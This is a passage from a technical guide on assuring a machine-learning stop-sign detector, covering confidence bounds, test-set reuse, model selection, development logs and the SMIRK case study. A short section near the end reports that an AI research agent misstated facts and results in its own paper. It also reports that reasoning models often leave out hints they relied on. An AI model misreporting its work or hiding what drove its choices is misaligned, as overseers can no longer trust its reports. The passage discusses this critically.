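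Real frames are not independent, and 30 frames of one muddy sign contain much less information than single frames of 30 signs. The usual correction divides the number of frames by a factor that depends on m, the number of frames per sign, and ρ, the correlation between the results for two frames of the same sign:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0 the frames are independent, and with ρ = 1 the detector gets all the frames of a sign right or all of them wrong. If there are 30 frames of each sign and ρ is 0.5, the 10,000 frames are equivalent to 10,000 / 15.5, or about 645, independent frames. With 645 frames and the same 95.8% accuracy, the Wilson formula gives a lower bound of 94.3%, which is below the bound for 1,000 independent frames.

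Filming each sign for longer barely helps. The 10,000 frames show about 333 signs. If the team used all 170 frames that the camera records on the approach to each sign, it would have nearly 57,000 frames, but they would be worth only about 663 independent frames. For the bound to reach 95%, the team needs more signs, about 1,040 at this correlation and an observed rate of 95.8%.

The team can estimate ρ from its own results. When every sign has m frames, the variance of the scores for individual signs is

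p(1 − p)(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m.

If p is 95.8% and each sign has 30 frames, the standard deviation between signs would be 3.7 percentage points with independent frames and 14.4 points with a correlation of 0.5. If the number of frames varies from sign to sign, the team can instead resample whole signs at random, with replacement, thousands of times and measure how much the overall rate varies. Signs filmed on the same foggy morning may also share errors, and the team should then resample whole drives.

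A margin of error taken from the spread of cross-validation scores can be too narrow. Across Roth's datasets, nominal 95% intervals calculated from this spread in the usual way contained the true value only 55% of the time.

Results by condition need the same treatment. The 958 correct frames might break down as follows.

| Condition | Frames, one per sign | Correct | Observed rate | Lower bound |
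|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 700 | 682 | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Rain | 150 | 142 | 94.7% | 90.8% |
| Low light | 100 | 92 | 92.0% | 86.4% |
| Fog | 50 | 42 | 84.0% | 73.8% |
| All | 1,000 | 958 | 95.8% | 94.6% |

Only clear daylight passes. The overall rate depends on the mix of conditions, and would have been 92.0% with equal numbers of frames from all four. The bounds for fog and low light are far below the observed rates because the samples are small. Even with no errors, the team needs at least 59 independent frames from a condition to claim a rate of 95% there with 95% confidence, by an exact calculation. Wilson's formula is slightly too lenient when there are no errors and gives a minimum of 52.

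These calculations pool the frames from all the signs. If SR1 is read more strictly, so that the 95% applies to each sign, the team should count signs rather than frames. A sign with 30 frames passes if the detector misses it in no more than one. No finite test can show that every sign on the road would pass, so the team has to state what share of signs may fail, based on the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that it accepts. If all 333 signs in the test pass, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.9% of signs would fail. If the detector's errors were perfectly correlated across the frames of each sign, the overall rate of 95.8% would mean that it had missed 14 of the 333 signs in every frame, and the car would have driven through 14 junctions.

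### Writing the justification

With figures like these J4.1 can be short. This version, with invented numbers, covers SR1 only.

> The internal test data contains 600 stop signs, with 30 frames of each. Every sign is at least 200 metres from any junction in the development data, and our image search found no near-duplicates between the two sets. After conversion for the car's computer, the detector was correct in 96.2% of frames. The 95% lower bound is 95.7%, allowing for a correlation of 0.1 between frames of the same sign. The detector found every sign in at least one frame, so with 95% confidence it would miss fewer than 0.5% of signs completely. We have at least 160 signs each for clear daylight, rain and low light, and the lower bound is above 95% in all three. We have only 40 signs in fog, where the detector was correct in 93% of frames, with a lower bound of 90%, so we do not claim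 that it meets SR1 in fog.

The main merit of this wording is that a reviewer can challenge every sentence. The figures also need supporting documents, so they are better written as claims under G4.2, with the test results and leakage checks attached. A team could reasonably use a smaller internal test as a filter and leave the full calculation to stage 5, where independent verifiers test the model again, provided that J4.1 gives the bound and states that it falls short. Even then, a bound of 94.6% does not justify writing that the results indicate compliance.

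### Conditions missing from the test data

A confidence bound applies only to frames collected in the same way as the test frames. The internal test data usually comes from the same collection as the development data, so it has the same gaps. In Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example, a team collects its images in Germany with a different camera from the one in the car. The team argues that the two cameras are comparable and removes signs that drivers would not see in Britain. Both steps are reasonable, but a perfect score on the German images could not confirm either. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a medical case in which models that detected pneumonia in images from one hospital did worse on images from another, because of subtle differences in how the hospitals produced them.

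Some gaps come from the requirements. MLR2 does not list snow among its conditions, so a test set built from that list could cover every condition and still contain no snow-covered signs. Combinations of conditions are a bigger problem. The levels that Paterson and colleagues give for the six listed conditions make 1,728 combinations. Some of these are impossible, but showing 95% in each of the rest could still take up to 102,000 signs, all detected correctly. Rare conditions are often missing from the test set. If one sign in a thousand has a branch across it at dusk, a test set of 333 signs has a 72% chance of containing none.

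Teams also create gaps in their data when they clean it. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that predicted autism after excluding the borderline cases, which are usually the hardest to diagnose. A road-sign team creates the same kind of gap if it deletes the frames its labellers could not agree on, because those include some of the frames on which a detector is most likely to fail.

The team can get a rough idea of how much a gap matters by leaving a whole town or type of weather out of the development data and testing on it. Adel and colleagues suggest similarly comparing performance on datasets with different characteristics, and treat a sharp fall as a sign that the model adapts badly. These tests give some indication of how the detector copes with unfamiliar conditions, but a detector that copes with an unfamiliar town may still fail in snow. J4.1 should therefore list the conditions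 missing from the test data. The engineers can then keep the car from driving itself in those conditions, or the verification team can start its own data collection with them.

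## Choosing among models that pass the internal test

The first candidate model rarely meets every requirement. Hawkins and colleagues therefore describe activity 11 as a loop in which the team tests a candidate, works out why it failed, changes the model or the data, and tests again. Each pass can improve the detector, but it also makes the internal test score a less reliable predictor of performance on the road.

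### Testing, changing and testing again

When a model misses a stop sign, the team looks for patterns in its failures, like the bright sunlight in the guidance's example, and collects more images taken in those conditions. Nobody can trace the error to one weight among millions, the way a programmer can usually trace a wrong output in ordinary software to a line of code. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the model development log may help. It might show that the failures began when the team stopped varying the brightness of its training images.

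This advice conflicts with the guidance's own rule on data leakage, because in the sunlight example the team studies the test images that the model got wrong. Paterson and colleagues are less strict in the 2025 article, where the internal test may show that more development is needed.

The harm depends on how much the team learns from the test. If the team collects sunny images at new junctions, the detector should improve, but its next score on the old test data will still be slightly too high, because the team has fixed only the weakness that the old images exposed. If the team adds the missed images themselves to the development data, the next score for sunshine means very little.

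It is safer to look for patterns in the failures on validation journeys and use the internal test only to check whether a candidate passes. A team that has to study failed test images should move them to the development data and collect replacements.

### Twenty chances to pass

A detector with a true detection rate of 94% fails SR1 but has about a 10% chance, as calculated earlier, of scoring the required 95% on 1,000 independent frames. If a team trains 20 such detectors and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

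1 − (1 − 0.10)²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

The team would then probably release a detector that does not meet SR1, with a test result that says it does.

Detectors trained on the same data tend to miss the same signs, so 20 tests on the same frames give fewer than 20 independent chances to pass, as with validation scores during tuning. The table is based on normally distributed scores with the same correlation between every pair.

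| Share of one detector's misses that another also misses | Correlation between scores | Chance that at least one of 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (independent errors) | 0 | 88% |
| 53% | 0.5 | 52% |
| 81% | 0.8 | 32% |
| 100% | 1 | 10% |

Real models probably belong in the lower half of this table. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that image classifiers of the time were highly similar, and that this similarity allows a test set to be reused more before models overfit to it, both in theory and in experiments.

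However, overlapping errors can make multiple passes weaker evidence for the training method than they appear. With a correlation of 0.8, when at least one of the 20 detectors passes, about six pass on average. All six may have passed because the same sample of frames happened to contain few difficult signs.

The simplest remedy is to test fewer models. If the team ranks its candidates on validation data and runs the internal test on only the top three, the chance of a false pass falls to at most 27%. That is still high, because a raw score of 95% is a weak pass mark.

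A better pass mark uses the confidence bound described earlier, corrected for the number of models. With a 95% bound, a detector just below the requirement has a 5% chance of passing. To limit the chance that any of 20 such detectors passes to 5%, the team allows each one 0.25%, which raises z in the formula from 1.645 to 2.807. On 1,000 frames, the pass mark rises from 962 correct to 970. A detector with an observed rate of 95.8% would need about 5,850 independent frames to pass, instead of 2,010.

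This correction is valid however much the candidates' errors overlap, though it is stricter than necessary when they overlap a lot. It also covers candidates the team trains one after another, provided the team learns only that each candidate failed its test. Once developers have studied the frames a candidate missed, they can fit the next one to those frames, and correcting for the number of candidates is no longer enough.

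The remaining remedy is fresh data. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, recommends ideally keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. In AMLAS, the verification data serves as this test set. It can also become less reliable with reuse, because a team that fails verification five times and submits a sixth model has had six chances to pass.

Collecting a new test set for every round is expensive. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an alternative called Thresholdout. According to the paper, using fresh data had been the only safe approach known until then. In Thresholdout, a program holds the test data and compares a model's score there with its score on the training data. If the two are close, it reports the training score. If they differ, it reports the test score with random noise added, which it can do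 only a limited number of times. The developers therefore learn little about individual test images.

Detectors usually score much higher on their training images than on new ones, so the program would soon use up its allowance. A team could compare the test score with the validation score instead. The noise is a bigger problem for SR1, because if it shifts scores by half a percentage point, it hides most of the difference between 95.8% and 95%.

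### What happened to heavily reused test sets

Machine-learning researchers have tested thousands of models on the same few public test sets, which should have caused serious overfitting. To see whether it had, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the best-known collections of labelled pictures. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then tested a wide range of existing models on the new images.

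Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. To find the cause, the researchers split the change in error into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

Here L_S and L_S′ are a model's errors on the old and new test sets, and L_D and L_D′ are its errors on the populations of images those sets were drawn from. The first bracket is the effect of tuning models to the old test set, the second is the effect of any difference between the populations, and the third is the effect of chance.

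The falls in accuracy were too large to be due to chance, since a test of 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about one percentage point. The models with the highest scores lost least, and the ranking hardly changed. If tuning to the old images had caused the falls, the later models should have lost most, because researchers had had longer to tune them. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their new images.

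This result is reassuring for researchers who want to know which of two models is better. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, takes this view and concludes that overfitting from reuse was not the main problem. The result should reassure a safety engineer less, because SR1 sets a level of performance and a ranking cannot show that a detector reaches it. Even the best models lost at least three points when the same collection procedure was carefully repeated, and a three-point loss would take a detector from 96% to 93%.

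*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examines 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a dataset. Competitors can submit many models and see their scores on one part of the test data, but a hidden part decides the final ranking. A model overfitted to the visible part should do worse on the hidden part. The study found little sign of this, and even among the best submissions the effect was typically under one percentage point of accuracy.

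The exceptions matter more for the stop-sign detector. One competition had about 4,000 test examples, all recorded from seven people. Another had a visible test set of only 90 examples, and in a third the organisers had not split the data at random. A test set of 10,000 frames showing only 333 signs has a milder form of the first problem, because many frames show the same sign. Kaggle competitors also never saw the correct answers for the test examples, whereas a team that follows the sunlight example studies its failures one by one.

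More recent evidence on tuning also shows that selection usually does little harm and occasionally does a lot. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* measured how common overtuning is in published records of tuning runs. Excluding runs in which tuning barely helped, it found no overtuning in about 60% of cases. In about 10%, the final choice was worse on new data than the first setting tried. Frequencies varied greatly between collections of runs, and in some collections more than 15% of cases were this bad.

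A team that reuses a large test set of independent examples, and sees only the scores, can therefore expect to overstate performance by less than a percentage point. It still has to allow for this error, because a detector that scores 95.8% is only 0.8 points above the requirement.

### When several candidates pass

Paterson and colleagues expect many candidates, several of which will meet all the requirements. They suggest plotting each one's results on SR1 and SR2, the limit on false detections, and choosing a model that is Pareto optimal. A model is Pareto optimal if no other candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. These models form the Pareto front. The plot might contain these five candidates, which have invented figures and all pass.

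| Candidate | Frames with a sign in which the detector finds it | Frames without a sign in which it reports one | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.4% | 0.20% | Yes |
| B | 96.1% | 0.45% | Yes |
| C | 96.0% | 0.60% | No, B is better on both |
| D | 97.0% | 0.90% | Yes |
| E | 95.2% | 0.35% | No, A is better on both |

The front rules out C and E. To choose among A, B and D, the team has to consider how each kind of error affects the car. If one frame in a hundred contains a stop sign, an hour of video at 30 frames a second has 1,080 frames with a sign and 106,920 without. Choosing D over A would avoid about 17 missed frames an hour but add about 750 false detections.

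The decision software determines whether this is a good exchange. If it brakes only after several detections in a row, most isolated false detections and misses are harmless. The team would learn more by running each candidate's output through that software, then comparing how often the car fails to stop and how often it brakes for nothing. Paterson and colleagues ask how missing a sign in a single frame affects the vehicle, which is less useful because the dangerous misses come in long runs.

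The right choice may also depend on where the car drives. Hawkins and colleagues describe five models that all exceed a minimum accuracy on each of ten object classes, with each model doing best on a different class. They note that the preferred trade-off may differ between rural and urban roads. A team that can release only one model should compare candidates in the setting where errors are most dangerous, or restrict where the car drives itself.

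Chance can also put models on the front. If 20 candidates are equally good and their two scores vary independently, the expected number on the front is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6.

A Pareto front of three or four models is not evidence that they are better than the rest. Before choosing one, the team should retest these models on data that was not used to select them. It should also check whether the differences between the models are larger than the differences between two runs with the same settings.

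### The decision threshold and the ROC curve

Each row in the table describes a detector at one confidence threshold, so D may be no better than A would be at a lower threshold. To compare the detectors themselves, the team needs their results at many thresholds.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows these results by plotting the share of real signs found against the share of negative cases that raise a false alarm, with one point for each threshold. A perfect detector would have a point in the top left corner, with every sign found and no false alarms. Teams often summarise the curve by the area under it, but most of that area covers false alarm rates far above the 1% that SR2 allows. It is better to compare the highest detection rate each detector reaches while keeping false alarms under 1%.

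Each threshold the team tries on the internal test data gives a model another chance to pass by luck, which is one reason to fix the threshold on validation data. Testing five candidate models at ten thresholds each would give 50 chances, although they would be far from independent. The guidance calls for selecting the best threshold as part of choosing a model but doesn't specify which data to use.

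Hawkins and colleagues illustrate these choices with the eye-referral system described earlier, which sorts patients into four levels of urgency. The developers plotted a ROC curve for identifying urgent cases and marked a threshold where they considered the performance balanced. Eight specialists then classified the same cases, and each appeared as a single point on the graph. A specialist whose point fell below or to the right of the curve did worse than the model, because at some threshold the model would have found more urgent cases with no more false alarms.

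The curve covers only urgent referrals, so Hawkins and colleagues also compare the counts of each type of error. They conclude that the model outperformed the first specialist on urgent cases wrongly sent to "routine", because the model made this error 13 times and the specialist made it 20 times.

The counts alone give this conclusion only modest support. If the model's 13 patients were all among the specialist's 20, all seven differences would favor the model, and chance would produce a result this one-sided only about one time in 64. If the two groups had no patients in common, chance would produce a difference as large as 13 against 20 about three times in ten. The team has to compare the results patient by patient to find out how much the two groups overlap.

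This comparison also covers only one of twelve error types and one of eight specialists. A model could send fewer urgent cases to "routine" because it sends more of them to "observation", which is a worse error. Hawkins and colleagues accept that a single comparator may be impossible when human performance varies so much. A team comparing its stop-sign detector with human drivers should choose the drivers and error types before the test, because with enough of both it can almost always find a favourable comparison.

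### Models that score alike and behave differently

Two models with the same score may still behave differently once deployed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Minor choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights, then determine which of these models the team gets.

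One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the average length of an infection in days. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of

β − 1/D.

Early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 1.2 and D = 1, so the two pairs fit the early data equally well. With the first pair, the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak; with the second, about 1.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model, the result depended on the value of D from which the search started.

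They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also ran the last stage of training 30 times for BiT, a larger model that other researchers had pre-trained on 300 million images. They tested all 80 models on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on heavily degraded versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The spread in the table is the standard deviation between models, in percentage points.

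| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | Spread | BiT accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

Changing the random seed had almost no effect on accuracy on ordinary pictures. The effect was about 20 times as large on pixelated pictures, where two copies of ResNet-50 could easily differ by five percentage points. The researchers found no reliable correlation between a model's accuracy on ordinary pictures and its accuracy on degraded ones, so the ordinary score did not help identify the better copy. Models that were accurate on pictures with one kind of damage were also not reliably accurate on pictures with another.

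The copies differed in how badly they failed on pixelated images, which shows that some had learnt features that survive pixelation better and that nothing in the training procedure favoured those copies. If unsuitable training data were the only cause, every copy should have failed to a similar degree.

The effect was largest on images so degraded that ResNet-50 misclassified four out of five. On images with altered brightness, the copies differed by only a few tenths of a point. More pre-training reduced the spread for pixelation but came with a larger spread for contrast. All these models were classifiers, so a team with a detector has to measure the effect for itself.

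D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, differing only in the random start of the final training stage. The models gave similar results on the four types of camera in the training data. On a fifth type, their accuracy varied more than on the standard test, and two models with nearly identical calibration on the first four types had markedly different calibration on the fifth. The test had only 287 images from the new camera, but they calculated that sampling error was unlikely to explain the difference. Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign team is in the same position, since it trains on images from one camera and fits another to the car.

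The second experiment used a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. The researchers trained 15 versions, with five random seeds for each of three network designs, and all had similar scores on the standard test. They then shifted the recorded time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that doctors do not need for the diagnosis. Neither change should matter much to a model that relies on the patient's physiology. Performance fell, and the versions differed more from one another. After these alterations, two versions that differed only in their seed changed their decisions for mostly different patients and times.

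Varying only the seed probably understates the problem. D'Amour and colleagues conjecture that changing other routine choices, such as the learning rate or the batch size, would reveal a much larger set of models with equal scores. In the 2026 study of 160,000 training runs discussed earlier, hyperparameters caused more variation than seeds, which is consistent with this conjecture.

### Using the differences to choose

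Models with equal scores can differ in ways that give the team a reason to prefer one. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests that match the application, and extra criteria for choosing among these models. For the stop-sign detector, the team could test every passing candidate on small signs, on signs in fog and on images from the car's own camera, then choose the one with the best result in its worst condition. Because the team used these images to choose the model, the reported result should come from different stress images.

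Averaging the outputs of several models is a common alternative to choosing one. D'Amour and colleagues warn that this may do no better than a careful choice, because some of the models may generalise badly. Running several networks on each frame would also strain the car's computer.

The team can also use its rejected candidates to find situations that the training data does not settle. If two detectors disagree about a frame, at least one of them is wrong, and the team can discover this without labelling the frame. In the ImageNet experiment, pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on about 25% of ordinary pictures from the classes ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, and on about 51% of ObjectNet pictures. A team could run ten candidates over thousands of miles of unlabelled video and see where they disagree. If most disagreements involve signs in low winter sun, the team needs more images of that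 kind. This method misses errors that all ten candidates share.

Extra constraints on training may not reduce performance much. D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs, and it did just as well on the standard test, though they treat this result as preliminary. A comparable step for the detector would be to train on versions of each image that simulate different cameras, then check that the candidates' results on the new camera differ less than before.

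### One model from a family

G4.3, the claim that the development approach is sufficient, and the three claims below it all concern the procedure that produced the model. A procedure can produce many models, but the team puts only one in the car. Suppose a procedure produces detectors whose true detection rates in fog average 96%, with a standard deviation of one point between seeds. The procedure looks sound because its average detector meets the 95% requirement, but about one in six of its detectors does not, and the team may deploy one of those.

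Repeated training runs can show how reliable the procedure is, but they take a lot of resources if the aim is to support a claim about one detector. If ten runs with different seeds all produce detectors that meet the requirement, the team can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of the procedure's detectors would fail to meet it. Lowering that figure to below 1% would take 299 runs without a failure. Testing the chosen detector directly takes far fewer resources and provides evidence about the detector that will be used in the car.

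D'Amour and colleagues make the same point about stress tests, whose results they take to describe individual trained models, not architectures or learning algorithms. G4.2 should therefore identify the exact weights file that the team tested, and the stress results should refer to the same file. The team's records should show how it chose that file from the others that passed. If the team later retrains with the same data and settings but a new seed, the result is a different model, and the old test results do not apply to it.

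## Keeping the model development log

The model development log is the only evidence cited for three of the six claims in the learning argument. In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues require the team to justify "all key decisions" in the log, including their effect on performance or robustness. In the 2025 article, Paterson and colleagues want the log to cover every decision point, with the reasons, and the known problems of the chosen type of model as well as its benefits. However, they write "should" where the guidance has "shall".

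Neither text defines "key decision". A workable test is whether a reasonable alternative could have changed the result for a safety requirement. By this test, key decisions include choosing the learning rate, choosing the input width and deleting frames that the labellers disagreed on. A search over 200 settings needs only one entry, which gives the ranges, the number of trials, the rule for selecting the final setting and a reference to a file with all 200 results.

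A team that combines techniques needs many training runs to record the effect of each choice. If it uses five techniques, such as mix-up and a learning-rate schedule, training once with all five and once with each left out takes six runs. Testing every combination takes 32 runs, or 96 with three random seeds each. The six runs can mislead if two techniques have the same effect, because removing either one changes little, so both look useless. A team that does only the six runs should note in the log that it did not test the other combinations.

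### What a useful entry contains

A useful log entry records the decision, the alternatives the team tried, the evidence, the safety requirement affected, the result that would have reversed the decision, and the date. Developers usually write down the decision and often the evidence. The safety requirement matters because a change that raises the average score can still lower the score relevant to a hazard. The result that would have reversed the decision is the hardest part to write and the most useful to a reviewer. If the team cannot name such a result, the evidence probably played no part in the decision.

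Hawkins and colleagues' example of a threshold entry gives only the threshold and the number of false positives it was meant to stay under. For the stop-sign detector, an entry of that kind might read:

> We set the confidence threshold to 0.35 to keep false detections in the development data under 1%.

A full entry for the same decision, with made-up figures, might look like this.

| Part | Entry |
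|---|---|
| Decision | Report a stop sign at a confidence of 0.35 or more. This applies only to weights file 0417-c, after conversion for the car's computer. |
| Alternatives tried | 0.30 and 0.40 |
| Evidence | Detection rate for 400 signs in fog, 30 frames each, from validation journeys that supplied no training images: 96.6% at 0.30, 95.9% at 0.35 and 95.2% at 0.40. The 95% lower bounds are 96.0%, 95.3% and 94.5%, allowing for a correlation of 0.1 between frames of the same sign. False detections in 60,000 frames without a stop sign: 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.3%. At 0.35, the rate was 4% in the 3,000 of these frames that show other red signs or octagonal advertisements. |
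| Requirements affected | SR1 in fog, the detector's worst condition, and SR2 |
| What would have reversed it | Our rule was to take the highest threshold with a lower bound of at least 95% in fog. If false detections at that threshold had reached 1%, we would have gone back to training. We will choose again if the weights, the conversion or the camera change. |
| Date and names | Rule written on 4 May 2026, results added on 6 May, with the names of the developer and the colleague who checked the figures |

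The short entry leaves out SR1, so a reviewer can't tell what the team gave up to keep false detections down. It also doesn't show the 4%. Look-alikes appear in one in twenty of the sign-free validation frames. In a town where they appeared in one frame in four, the overall false detection rate would rise to about 1.2%, and the detector would breach SR2 with the same weights and threshold.

### Reasons after the fact, missing runs and bare settings

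It is easy to spoil a log by writing the reasons for a change after seeing its results. Suppose that a team adds mix-up to improve detection in fog. Detection improves in low light but not in fog, and the log then states that the team added mix-up to improve detection in low light. The figures are all true, but the entry makes an unexpected result, which may not recur in a second run, look like a successful prediction. The psychologist Norbert Kerr described this habit among scientists in *HARKing: Hypothesizing After the Results are Known* (1998).

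The remedy is to write the reason and the expected result before the run starts, as with the rule in the threshold entry. A reviewer can then compare the time of the entry with the time of the run. Developers can set the date on a Git commit (a saved version of the code) by hand, so the time a shared server received the entry is better evidence.

Teams also leave out failed runs, often because a failure seems not worth recording. Suppose five runs with different seeds produce four detectors that meet SR1 and one that finds only 91% of signs. A log with only the four successes makes the training procedure look reliable, and the team may retrain a year later without expecting trouble. The missing runs also matter for the corrected pass mark, which depends on how many candidates the team tested. One way to find missing runs is to compare the log with the computing bill. If the log lists 40 runs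 of 12 hours each and the account shows 900 hours of graphics-card time, the team should be able to explain the other 420 hours, much of which may be debugging.

The most common fault in a model development log is a setting recorded without a reason, usually because it is a default value that somebody else chose for another purpose. For example, YOLOv5's standard training settings flip half of the training images left to right. This is harmless for pedestrians, but it turns a "turn left" sign into "turn right" while keeping the label, and it shows the detector stop signs with mirrored lettering, which no road has. From an entry that reads "default augmentation", a reviewer cannot tell whether anybody thought about this.

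### What experiment-tracking tools can record

Tools such as MLflow and Weights & Biases solve part of the problem. After a developer adds a few lines to the training script, the tool stores each run's hyperparameters, code version, scores during training, output files, and whether it finished or crashed. Failed runs go into the log without anybody deciding to include them, and nobody has to copy figures by hand.

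The record still has gaps. Developers can delete runs, so a reviewer should ask who had permission to do so. The code version is a commit number, which by itself does not cover uncommitted edits. The tool may also store only the name of the training data, and the contents of a folder called "fog_images" can change from one week to the next. Version control for data solves this, but the files are large.

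Other gaps come from decisions that involve no run. The tool has no record of a developer reading a benchmark and dropping the transformer from the shortlist, or looking through the failed images from the internal test before collecting more data. It can store a search range of 0.0001 to 0.1 but not the reason for it. A safety case that cites a dashboard of 500 runs as its log therefore documents the decisions without justifying them. The log and the tool work best together, with each log entry giving the decision and the reasons for it and citing the supporting runs by number.

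Some teams now leave part of this work to AI agents, programs built on language models that edit code and launch training runs by themselves. An agent's complete list of commands can be a better record than a developer's notebook, but the agent's written account of the work needs more caution. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that ran machine-learning experiments and wrote papers about them. One of its papers named the wrong model of graphics card, gave a version of PyTorch that the system had guessed, and presented a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement.

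The reasons an AI agent gives for a choice may also differ from what produced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions and examined cases where a model had used the hint. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models may do better, but a team can avoid relying on that by taking facts such as software versions from the tracking tool, and by accepting an agent's reason for a decision only if the agent wrote it before the run, with a prediction that the run could contradict.

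### SMIRK, a complete public example

SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that works only in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), by Markus Borg and colleagues, publishes the system's full safety case, including the development log. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5s detector checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. An autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress and reproduce its input, then rejects objects that look unlike the training data, because it reproduces unfamiliar objects badly. This is meant to stop the car from braking for something harmless.

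The simulator has eight human figures and five plain shapes, such as cones and spheres. Borg and colleagues divided these among the data sets so that no human figure in the development data appears in the internal test or verification data. They also kept frames from the same video sequence together when they split the development data into training and validation sets. Both precautions guard against leakage, and they explain their reasons in the paper.

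The reasons for the other training decisions vary a lot in quality.

| Decision | Reason given | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | Best balance of speed and accuracy | Tests published by the detector's developers, then a feasibility check |
| Standard activation functions, optimiser and loss | They are the defaults | Assertion |
| No pre-trained weights, 10 passes through the data, batches of 8 | None | Assertion |
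| Confidence threshold of 0.448 | False positives in 0.1% of images | Measurement on 27,843 validation images |
| Frames with cylinders in the training data | The detector needs them to tell people from plain shapes | The team's own experiments |
| Autoencoder sees the detected object, stretched to a standard shape | It worked best of three ways to crop the image | The team's own comparison |
| Autoencoder switched off within 10 metres | It cannot reliably tell people from cylinders at close range | The team's own comparison of four distances |

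Most of the comparisons are outside the log, which covers the data split, the training passes, the batch size and the threshold. The cylinder experiments and the three ways of cropping are in a section on lessons learned, and the comparison of distances is in a list of known faults. A reviewer who followed the safety argument from the claims to the log would find the settings but miss the comparisons, which are better evidence.

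The log has no field for the requirement affected, so a weakness in the choice of YOLOv5s is easy to miss. SMIRK has to process 10 images a second, or one every 100 milliseconds. In system tests the median processing time was 22 milliseconds and the longest was 51.6. This left room for a larger detector, and "best balance" does not explain why the team preferred a faster one. The choice did little harm, because YOLOv5s missed very few pedestrians in the simulator, but the same entry would be a poor precedent for a car on a real road.

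### Where SMIRK's internal test disagreed with its log

Borg and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.448 to keep false positives to 0.1% of the validation images, which is also the limit in the requirement. The results below are for 139,526 internal test images and 208,884 verification images. A team independent of the developers did the verification.

| Requirement | Limit | Internal test, detector alone | Internal test, with autoencoder | Verification, detector alone | Verification, with autoencoder |
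|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians correctly detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sets of 5 frames with 2 or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false positives fourfold in the internal test, probably because its threshold had looked safe on validation data with a different mixture of images. Only 0.23% of the development images contained cylinders, or about 64 images in a validation set of this size, and the detector had trained on cylinders. The internal test used cones and spheres, which were new to the detector, and about 3% of the test images contained no pedestrian.

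Even the 0.42% figure makes the detector look better than it was, because nearly all the test images contained a pedestrian. About 4,100 images within 80 metres contained none, and the detector reported a pedestrian in roughly one in ten of them. The autoencoder rejected all of these false detections, so the two networks together met the requirement. However, the safety case identifies "the ML model" as the detector. Taken literally, the AMLAS claim that the selected model satisfies its requirements on the internal test data (G4.2) is therefore false for SMIRK unless "model" means both networks.

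The detection rate, by contrast, makes SMIRK look worse than it is. Borg and colleagues wrongly divided the number of correct detections by the number of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector could not have scored above 96.1% in the internal test. SMIRK's detector found 99.8% of the pedestrians when only images that contain one are counted. The score also depends on the share of images without a pedestrian. If that share had been 10%, a perfect detector would have failed the 93% requirement.

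The autoencoder has its own threshold, 0.004. Borg and colleagues set it so that the autoencoder rejected about as many validation images as there were outliers among them. That reason concerns only false braking, and the entry has nothing about missed pedestrians. On the verification data, the autoencoder made the system miss 2,762 more images of pedestrians, all within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 (92%) showed the male road worker, a pedestrian type whose clothing was not in the development data.

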